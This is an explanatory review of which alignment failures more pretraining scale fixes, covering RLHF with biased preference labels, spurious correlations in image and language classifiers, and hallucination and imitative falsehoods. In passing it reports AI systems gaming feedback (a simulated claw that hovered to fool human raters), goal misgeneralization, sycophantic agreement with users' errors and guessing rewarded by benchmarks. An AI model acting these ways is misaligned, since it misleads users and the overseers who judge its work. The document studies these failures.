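# Which alignment failures more pretraining scale can fix and which it cannot

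## Gaps in training, biased feedback, and what scale means

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Alignment failures vary. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's mistake, and a game-playing program may become skilled at reaching the wrong object. Developers have improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) write in *Inverse Scaling* that this usually and predictably lowers the models' overall prediction error. They also ran a public contest to find exceptions and collected 11 datasets on which bigger models did worse. They attribute these results partly to flaws in the training objective and the training data. More scale therefore does not fix every failure, and whether it fixes a given one may depend on the cause.

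### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot starts as a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the parameters until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, compares a base model with a model that has had later training, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of dated events and a remark about calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has the later training, gave Bush's name and the dates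 of his two terms, then stopped.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset chosen to shape how the model behaves, makes that difference. The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 model by OpenAI, and Lambert describes its three steps and the amount of data used in each. Developers first trained the base model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then collected preference data for about 33,000 prompts by having people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. They used these labels to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. In the last step, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot's parameters to favour the kind of answer that scored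 well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, after this last step.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give two reasons for training on comparisons: people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct text to imitate. But the chatbot then trains against a learned stand-in for human judgment. It can drift towards answers that exploit the stand-in's weaknesses, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

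Current recipes have more stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a pair of open models released that year. The company first trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Later training also takes more computing power than it used to. Lambert puts it at only about 5% of the total for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, and expects the share to keep growing. It is harder to attribute a change in behaviour to pretraining when the later stages are changing too.

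### Parameters, data, compute and diversity

"Scaling up" a model can mean any of four things, including adding parameters and adding pretraining data, which is usually counted in tokens. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller, Flash, has 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* reports almost the same amount of data for both, 33 trillion tokens for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash, so a comparison of their base models is mostly a comparison of parameter counts.

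Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is commonly approximated as six times the parameters times the training tokens, a formula Canale (2026) uses in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* to estimate the compute for fine-tuning. The DeepSeek models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token (49 billion in Pro, 13 billion in Flash). *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) explains that compute depends on these active parameters rather than the total. On that basis, Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and Flash's about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Pro has more than five times as many total parameters as Flash but used slightly less than four times as much compute.

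A smaller model can also be as capable as a larger one. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash, a later model than V4-Pro, on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters. DeepSeek credits better training data, but it also changed the architecture, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

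Diversity is the variety of the data, and more data need not mean more variety. A million extra photographs of the same street at noon add very little. Diversity also interacts with the other quantities. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained small language models on artificial sequences that combined facts with a varying number of statistical templates. More templates improved generalization only when training ran long enough, and when training was short, an intermediate number worked best. These were toy models, but the lesson is sensible to apply to larger ones. A developer who adds variety without adding compute may see no benefit, and a study that varies the two together cannot separate their effects.

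### Three sources of failure

Many failures appear only after training, when a model encounters data that differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a program that identifies tumours in tissue slides from one hospital but does badly on slides from another. A shift can also cause errors when the new data contain nothing unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on photos where 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The background is then a spurious correlation, a feature that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. A classifier that relies on the background will tend to misclassify dogs on sofas, even though it has seen both dogs and sofas before. Cohen-Wang and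 colleagues found that pretraining helps image classifiers with new kinds of input but not with biases in the dataset.

It is useful to sort failures by what went wrong in training, and three sources cover most of the ground.

- Missing coverage: the training data contained nothing, or almost nothing, like the situation in which the model fails. A classifier that has seen only daytime photographs fails at night.
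- Ambiguous training data: the intended rule and an unintended one give the same answers throughout training. An agent rewarded for opening boxes, in levels where keys were scarce, learned to gather keys and kept gathering them when it had more than it could use.
- Biased feedback: the labels or rewards favour the wrong behaviour. People who were training a simulated claw to grasp a ball gave high marks to one that merely hovered between the ball and the camera.

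*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) reviews the earlier experiments that the box and claw examples come from. The sorting by source is this reference's own, and real failures can have more than one source. In the cat and dog example, if every cat were indoors and every dog outdoors, the data would be fully ambiguous. At 90%, the remaining photographs favour the intended rule, but they are few, and a classifier can score well while mostly ignoring them. InstructGPT is harder to classify. It gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that it had learned the wrong goal from its training. Too few examples of refusing such questions could produce the same behaviour, as could raters who rewarded helpfulness whatever the request, and the answers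 alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Added ability can reduce a failure or make it worse, depending on the cause. Ngo and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that rates those outcomes. Better predictions help if the agent is clumsy because it predicts poorly, but if its ratings are wrong, they make it more effective at reaching outcomes nobody wanted. They call this second failure goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Most language models aren't divided so cleanly into parts, but the thought experiment shows why results on a test of general ability can improve while the failure gets worse.

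### Why more biased labels do not help

Biased feedback is the source for which a short calculation shows most clearly what extra data can do. To get from people's choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

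Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training finds the scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood.

Now suppose that a user states something false. The chatbot can give a correct answer that contradicts the user or a wrong one that agrees, and annotators choose the agreeable wrong answer in 55% of pairs. Write d for the score of the correct answer minus the score of the agreeable one, and suppose that the correct answer wins k of n comparisons. The logarithm of the likelihood is k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P), where P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). It is highest when P equals k/n, which means that d = ln(k/(n − k)). As the number of pairs grows, k/n settles at 0.45 and the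 fitted gap tends to

ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

The correct answer ends up with the lower score, and RLHF will then push the chatbot away from it.

With 100 pairs, the standard error of this estimate (its typical distance from −0.20) is also about 0.20. In roughly 13% of such samples, the correct answer would win a majority by luck and the fitted gap would be positive. With a thousand times more pairs, the standard error shrinks to 0.006 and such lucky majorities practically disappear. The extra labels make the estimate of −0.20 more precise but do not move it towards a positive value. If annotators had a reference work to hand and chose the correct answer in 60% of pairs, their different labels would move the fitted gap towards ln(0.60/0.40), about +0.41.

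In a real reward model, annotators' judgments about one prompt affect the scores for others, because the model does not fit each pair of answers separately. In the simplest version Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features from the pretrained network. A larger network with finer features might learn that annotators prefer correct answers about arithmetic and agreeable ones about politics. It would then model the annotators more accurately, but the scores on political questions would still favour the wrong answer.

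Statisticians describe the same thing by splitting the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the right value, and variance is the spread of the estimates around their average when the exercise is repeated with fresh data. Suppose the right gap is +0.20, which a 55% majority for the correct answer would produce. The bias is then −0.40, and its square is 0.16. The variance is about 0.04 with 100 pairs and 0.00004 with 100,000. The total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, therefore falls from 0.20 to about 0.16, and it can't fall below 0.16 because more pairs reduce only the variance.

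In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply this equation in a different sense, to one finished model, by asking it the same question at least 30 times with different random seeds. Bias is then the model's tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance is its inconsistency from one try to the next. In Qwen3, a family of open models, larger models made fewer errors. On the hardest questions, however, variance tended to make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models grew, though the trend was noisy. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) raises a serious objection to that measure. Whenever a model's most common answer is right, all of its error counts as variance, so a model that is wrong once in 30 tries looks as incoherent as one that is wrong almost half the time. Four alternative measures of inconsistency fell from the smallest to the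 largest model in all three families tested. The claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions is therefore doubtful. The distinction between consistent and inconsistent error is still useful, because taking the majority answer over several tries removes much of the inconsistency but does not correct a consistent mistake.

### What would count as scale fixing a failure

Scale fixes a failure if the failure rate falls as scale grows while the later training stays the same. Later training seldom stays the same between successive commercial releases. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, for instance, describes later training that kept V4's methods but made substantive changes to the data. If the new model flatters its users less, the cause could be either pretraining or the later training. A cleaner test is to give the same fine-tuning to base models of several sizes, all pretrained on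 the same data. Canale recommends at least five sizes spanning a factor of a hundred, and names Pythia, a family of research models pretrained on the same data in the same order, as one that qualifies.

Scale may also affect how much effort it takes to correct a failure. Canale calls the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target its alignment burden, and measured one such burden from public data on Pythia classifiers, including a spam filter. Attackers can fool these classifiers by adding text to a message, and developers can defend them by training on examples of the attack. The target was an attack success rate of 10% or less. Larger versions of the spam filter needed fewer training examples to reach it but more compute, because each example takes more compute to process in a larger model. The compute needed rose roughly as the 0.6 power of the parameter count, but fell as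 a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

With scale, the correction therefore took fewer resources by two measures and more by a third, and pretraining did not make it unnecessary in any case. The exponent is also less certain than it looks, because the smaller models went through more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their resource use.

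Even a clean trend may not continue beyond the sizes tested. McKenzie and colleagues' contest covered models of up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the same 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved on one. Canale notes that most published comparisons of safety across model sizes use two to five sizes from one family, few enough to miss such a reversal.

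## Pretrained image classifiers under two kinds of shift

Comparisons of language models often cover only a few sizes. Image classifiers are easier to compare in bulk because researchers have published so many. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 133 of them to ask whether a larger model with more pretraining data would cope with any distribution shift, or whether pretraining has limits that scale cannot remove. All 133 classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Of these, 78 were trained from scratch, meaning they started from random weights and learned from ImageNet alone. The other 55 were pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

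### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted data as well, so a raw comparison would credit pretraining with gains that any improvement brings. For many shifts, the two accuracies of models trained from scratch follow a regular pattern. If each model's accuracy on the shifted data is plotted against its accuracy on the original data, after a standard rescaling of the percentages, the points fall close to a straight line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

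effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy predicted by the line

Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy on the shifted data for a model that scores 80% on the original data, and 74% for one that scores 85%. A pretrained model that scores 85% on the original data and 80% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points. One that scores 85% and 74% has an effective robustness of zero, although it makes fewer mistakes on the shifted data than the model with 80% on the original data. Zero effective robustness means that pretraining improved accuracy on the shifted data only as much as the general gain in accuracy predicts, so the failure rate can still fall.

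ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set that closely resembles the original. The 55 pretrained models included some with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 2 billion image-text pairs of pretraining data, but the best effective robustness any of them had on ImageNet-V2 was only 1.80%. Some of the same models had much higher effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of sketches of the same categories.

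### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference by whether the shifted data contain anything new. A shift is in-support if every input in the shifted data could reasonably have appeared in the original data. Reversing the proportions in the earlier example, where 90% of cats were indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, would be an in-support shift because the training data already included some outdoor cats. A shift is out-of-support if some inputs could not reasonably have appeared in the original data, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is tested on photographs taken at night.

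Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs do not vary in every possible direction, and that some set of weights minimizes the training loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, then ends at

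final weights = w* + (the part of the starting weights orthogonal to the fine-tuning data)

The first term, w*, depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second term covers the directions orthogonal (at right angles) to all the fine-tuning inputs. The proof uses the fact that every update is a weighted sum of those inputs, so it cannot move the weights in any direction orthogonal to them.

An image classifier trained only on daytime photographs might have a feature that measures the glare of street lamps and equals zero in every training image. The feature's weight is always multiplied by zero, so it affects no prediction during training and never changes. At night the feature is no longer zero, so the starting weight matters. Pretraining may have set that weight sensibly, whereas a random start will not have. Both starts lead to the same predictions on daytime photographs, so in this setting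 pretraining can change behaviour only on inputs that contain something new.

The theorem assumes a linear model with fixed features, but pretraining changes a neural network's features. In the cats and dogs example, if a logistic regression had one feature that captured the animal's shape well and another for the background, enough training on the 90% data would put nearly all the weight on shape, because the background adds no information once the shape is known. A classifier relies on the background when its features describe the animal poorly, and pretraining could improve those features. The theorem therefore leaves open whether pretraining reduces a real network's reliance on the background.

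### Tests on altered and natural images

To find out, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the shifts were in-support:

- Spurious tint: half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their category and the rest a random tint. In the shifted data every tint was random.
- Label shift: 500 of the categories supplied 20% of the training images and 80% of the shifted ones.

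The other two shifts were out-of-support. In one, tints appeared only in the shifted data, and in the other, the shifted images were upside down. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained networks on each version, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. It stayed near zero when they varied the strength of the in-support biases, except when 90% of the training images carried their category's tint. In that case, the pretrained models did better than the line predicted.

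Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images. The researchers separated the two by training another classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the shifted images, then using its output to estimate how likely each image was to have come from ImageNet. Pretraining helped far more on the unfamiliar, or out-of-support, images than on the familiar ones, both in ImageNet Sketch and in ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions. The gap remained after they reweighted the images to make both groups equally difficult.

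The evidence on familiar natural images is thin, because only 162 of about 50,900 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions counted as in-support. The ImageNet-V2 results also fit the account poorly. The method classed 8,080 of that dataset's 10,000 images as out-of-support, yet pretraining gave little effective robustness on them. The researchers suggest that these images may be harder without requiring much extrapolation. That is plausible, but it means that an image can be statistically distinguishable from the training data without being new in a way that pretraining helps with.

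### Removing the bias separately

Last-layer retraining is one way to remove a dataset's bias when pretraining does not, and it takes little compute. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into features, and the last layer weighs the features to reach a decision. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed a version in which developers train a network normally, discard its last layer and fit a new one to held-out data with equal numbers of images from every group. In the cats and dogs example, the groups would be indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

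On Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds that mostly appear against matching backgrounds, retraining the last layer on balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of about 93%. A network never fine-tuned on the bird photographs still reached 88.7% with a new last layer. Its pretrained features already held most of the information the task needed, and the new layer learned better weights for them from the balanced data.

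Later work found that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out data appeared to share the training data's imbalance. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit mainly to better group balance in the held-out set. Retraining gave large improvements over ordinary training when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and no improvement when the two had the same balance. The experiments did not support the paper's initial hypothesis that the benefit was a side effect of how networks compress their features late in training.

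Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined this method with pretraining on a satellite-image task. The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, so a classifier had to extrapolate in time. Some regions of the world were also under-represented, and the score was accuracy on the region where the classifier did worst. Pretraining and last-layer retraining each gave some effective robustness, and the two together gave more. The two methods corrected largely different images, which is good evidence that they address different failures. In a second test, on artificial shifts, the corrected images overlapped more, perhaps because every image required both extrapolation and resistance to a misleading tint.

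The researchers then tried replacing the biased data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can predict hair colour partly from gender. CLIP fine-tuned on the full collection had very little effective robustness. The researchers took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to copy each one with the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images, counting both originals and copies, produced a classifier that was accurate and more robust than the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. It also generalized better to men than classifiers trained from scratch on the same kind of data, which needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy. Pretraining made up for the missing variety, but only once gender no longer predicted hair colour in the small dataset.

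The bias in these tests enters during fine-tuning, so a model that skips fine-tuning can avoid it. CLIP, for example, can classify images from a written description of the categories. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that models used this way are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, though usually less accurate on the original data. Combining the two models can recover some of the robustness. But pretraining can also introduce biases. They cite a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball category. The network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset without that category, while a network trained from scratch on the second dataset did not have this sensitivity.

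### Learning from a few counterexamples

Language models provide the most important challenge to the rule. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. Pairs that share most of their words are usually labelled "implies", so word overlap is spuriously correlated with that label. The test set HANS contains pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists". Tu and colleagues ran a similar test on paraphrases, training on question pairs from Quora and testing on PAWS, whose pairs share their words but often differ in meaning.

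The models were BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models with the same architecture. RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million.

| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, from scratch | none | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
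| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

More parameters and more text both helped a great deal on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, but made little difference on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to counterexamples in the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs (fewer than 1 in 500) in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the label is not "implies". When the researchers removed these pairs, and then pairs with slightly less overlap, accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models did no better than models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower accuracy.

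The Quora data also contain 247 counterexamples, but PAWS sentences are longer and more complex. Even models trained directly on nearly 12,000 PAWS examples struggled to reach 90%, whereas models trained on HANS quickly reached 100%. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how difficult the intended rule is.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues see the result as consistent with their own. They argue that when counterexamples are very rare, the shift is close to out-of-support, and pretraining helps the model extrapolate from the few available. This would also explain their exception at 90% tint. But the benefit of pretraining disappeared when the counterexamples were removed altogether, even though this should push the shift further out of support, where pretraining should help most.

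Their theorem suggests a solution to this problem. Suppose a logistic regression has two features, one intended and one spurious, each equal to +1 or −1. In the fine-tuning data, the two features always agree, and the labels match them 90% of the time. The best fit requires the two weights to add up to ln 9, about 2.20, but the data do not determine how to divide that total. Starting weights of (0, 0) end at about (1.10, 1.10), and those of (2, 0) end at about (2.10, 0.10). On a new input where the intended feature is +1 and the spurious one is −1, the first model gives the intended answer a probability of 50% and the second gives it 88%. Starting weights of (0, 2) would give it only 12%.

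When the fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples, pretraining can help, do nothing or do harm, depending on which feature the model favoured before fine-tuning. BERT and RoBERTa evidently did not favour sentence structure over shared words strongly enough. In theory, a few counterexamples are enough to determine how much weight each feature gets, regardless of the starting point. But they contribute so little to each update that training responds to them slowly, and a good starting point can matter for a long time. This fits the training curves that Tu and colleagues report, in which the loss on counterexamples took more than 15 passes through the data to approach zero. When counterexamples are plentiful, as in the test with 50% tint, the fine-tuning data largely determine the outcome.

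More pretraining can also change which feature a model favours. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published base model, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks in which two rules predicted every training label equally well. In one task, the label could depend on whether the main verb ended in "-ing" or on whether the sentence contained "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different labels.

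Models with little pretraining could already recognize the grammatical features when the task required it, but they used the superficial rule when both worked. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words used the grammatical rule with some regularity. The researchers also replaced 0.1% to 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, and models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of them to switch to the grammatical rule. Some of the models pretrained on less text were also smaller, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result goes against a simple division in which scale repairs gaps but not spurious correlations, because more pretraining can make a model more likely to use the intended rule when the fine-tuning data fit two.

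Emphasizing the counterexamples can be as effective as using a larger model. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned BERT base a second time on examples that a much simpler model had either failed to learn or learned and then forgotten, a disproportionate share of which were counterexamples. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, almost as large a gain as switching to BERT large had given, while a second round on random examples gave only 63.6%. On PAWS, where scale had made little difference, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8%. Accuracy on the original tasks fell by one or two points.

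### Size and balance together

The effects of pretraining and balancing may also depend on each other. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. With suitable class balancing, which gives each label equal weight, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models large enough to fit every training example and 40 points among models too small to do so. On imbalanced data, or with the wrong balancing method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew.

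Class balancing does not remove the spurious correlation. In CelebA it gives blond and non-blond people equal weight, but men remain rare among the blond people. Larger models therefore did better on the rare group while much of the bias remained. This does not directly contradict the near-zero effective robustness in the image tests, because worst-group accuracy also includes gains that come with better overall accuracy. Those gains still matter to a developer who cares about the number of errors. The balancing method also mattered, because sampling the rarer class more often led models to overfit its few unusual members. On CelebA and a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training with this method.

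### Spurious correlations in larger language models

Recent tests on much larger language models show a less clear benefit from scale. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the fine-tuning examples for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. Across 162 fine-tuned models, the higher share sometimes reduced accuracy, sometimes made no difference and occasionally raised it. The researchers thought that larger models might be more robust but called the evidence inconclusive. The comparison also used models already trained to follow instructions rather than base models.

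*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using the Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had the same fine-tuning examples and very similar later training. The researchers measured three accidental habits: giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, leaving out the usual introduction when a prompt contained "Write a Python function", and using a particular format for mathematics problems that came with a character's backstory. The smallest model picked up the habits most consistently, but all three models showed them clearly, and there was no obvious trend with size. With only three sizes and three habits, the comparison could have missed a modest effect of scale, but it does rule out the idea that a fiftyfold increase in parameters makes such habits disappear.

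Some of these habits produce errors. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Its training data are not public, but Murray and colleagues traced a similar failure in Tülu 3 to about 250 training examples. These examples asked questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and gave answers that rejected the premise. The model learned to associate the form of the question with a denial, so it also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

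One possible fix is the fine-tuning method proposed in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), which looks for the spurious factor without human labels and restricts updates so that the model does not come to rely on it in new ways. Murray and colleagues instead changed the data, training models with fewer of the false-premise questions or with added questions of the same form whose premises were true. Both changes made the models less likely to reject true statements, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. None of these datasets tests what happens when the labels themselves favour the wrong behaviour, as biased preference labels do.

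## Errors and prejudices learned from pretraining text

In most of the classifier experiments, the misleading pattern was in the fine-tuning data, and pretraining was a possible remedy. But pretraining text itself leaves out most facts about most people, repeats popular errors and contains racial stereotypes. A larger model that predicts this text better could reproduce some of these faults more faithfully.

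### Facts that appear once

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They argue that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random false ones. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of false statements it could plausibly make. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

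error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as valid and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model sorts right dates from wrong ones no better than chance and misclassifies about half of the statements. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100% for such birthdays.

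The remaining question is how often a model meets a birthday it has never seen. Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample has missed is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are singletons, about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A base model imitates the text, so it gives dates for these people too, and nearly all of them are wrong. The full bound for a model trained on N statements is

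error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million statements and perfect calibration, the floor is about 18%. With one million statements the correction term is larger and the guaranteed floor is only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the true floor cannot be much higher than that.

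The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, because no network can work out an arbitrary date it never saw. More data can help a lot or a little, depending on whom the new text mentions. If text is equally likely to mention any of a million people, a million random birthday statements have a singleton rate of about 37%, and three million lower it to 5%. Real text mentions people much less evenly. If mentions of the k-th most famous person are proportional to 1/k^1.25 and the list never ends, ten times as much text lowers the singleton rate by little more than a third.

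The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. A second version avoids this by adding an assumption about how probable the facts are.

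Some errors disappear with a better model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and reliably counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so missing facts probably don't explain V3's error. An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. If the pronoun is at the start of the sentence, the model cannot use it to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". It therefore gets at least half of such cases wrong however much text it is trained on, a limit that doesn't apply to a model that can use the whole sentence.

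### Grading that rewards guessing

A model that lacks the data to give the right date could still say that it does not know, and later training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about discourage such answers. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

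Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess that has probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Every guess is therefore worth making, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

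which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points and a random birthday guess loses almost 9 points on average.

Models hallucinate about rare facts partly because their training text lacks those facts and partly because feedback in training does not teach them to decline when unsure. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people missing from its training text. If it always guesses, it gives about 200 false answers. Adding text that gives the birthdays of half of these people would correct about 100 of those answers. Rewarding the model for declining when unsure could remove nearly all 200 false answers, provided the model can tell what it does not know, but it would not add any correct answers.

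The evidence that feedback encourages guessing is weaker. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy when answers are marked only right or wrong, but they did not train models under two marking schemes and compare them. They also cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, so human feedback does not always favour guessing.

### Popular misconceptions

Rare facts are hard for models because the training text contains too little about them, whereas popular misconceptions appear in it often. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the training text. They expected scale to reduce ordinary errors, such as GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123, which nothing in its training favoured. But they expected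 scale to increase imitative falsehoods, because a larger model is better at learning what people tend to write.

Human judges rated the answers of larger models as less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

| GPT-3 parameters | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
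| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

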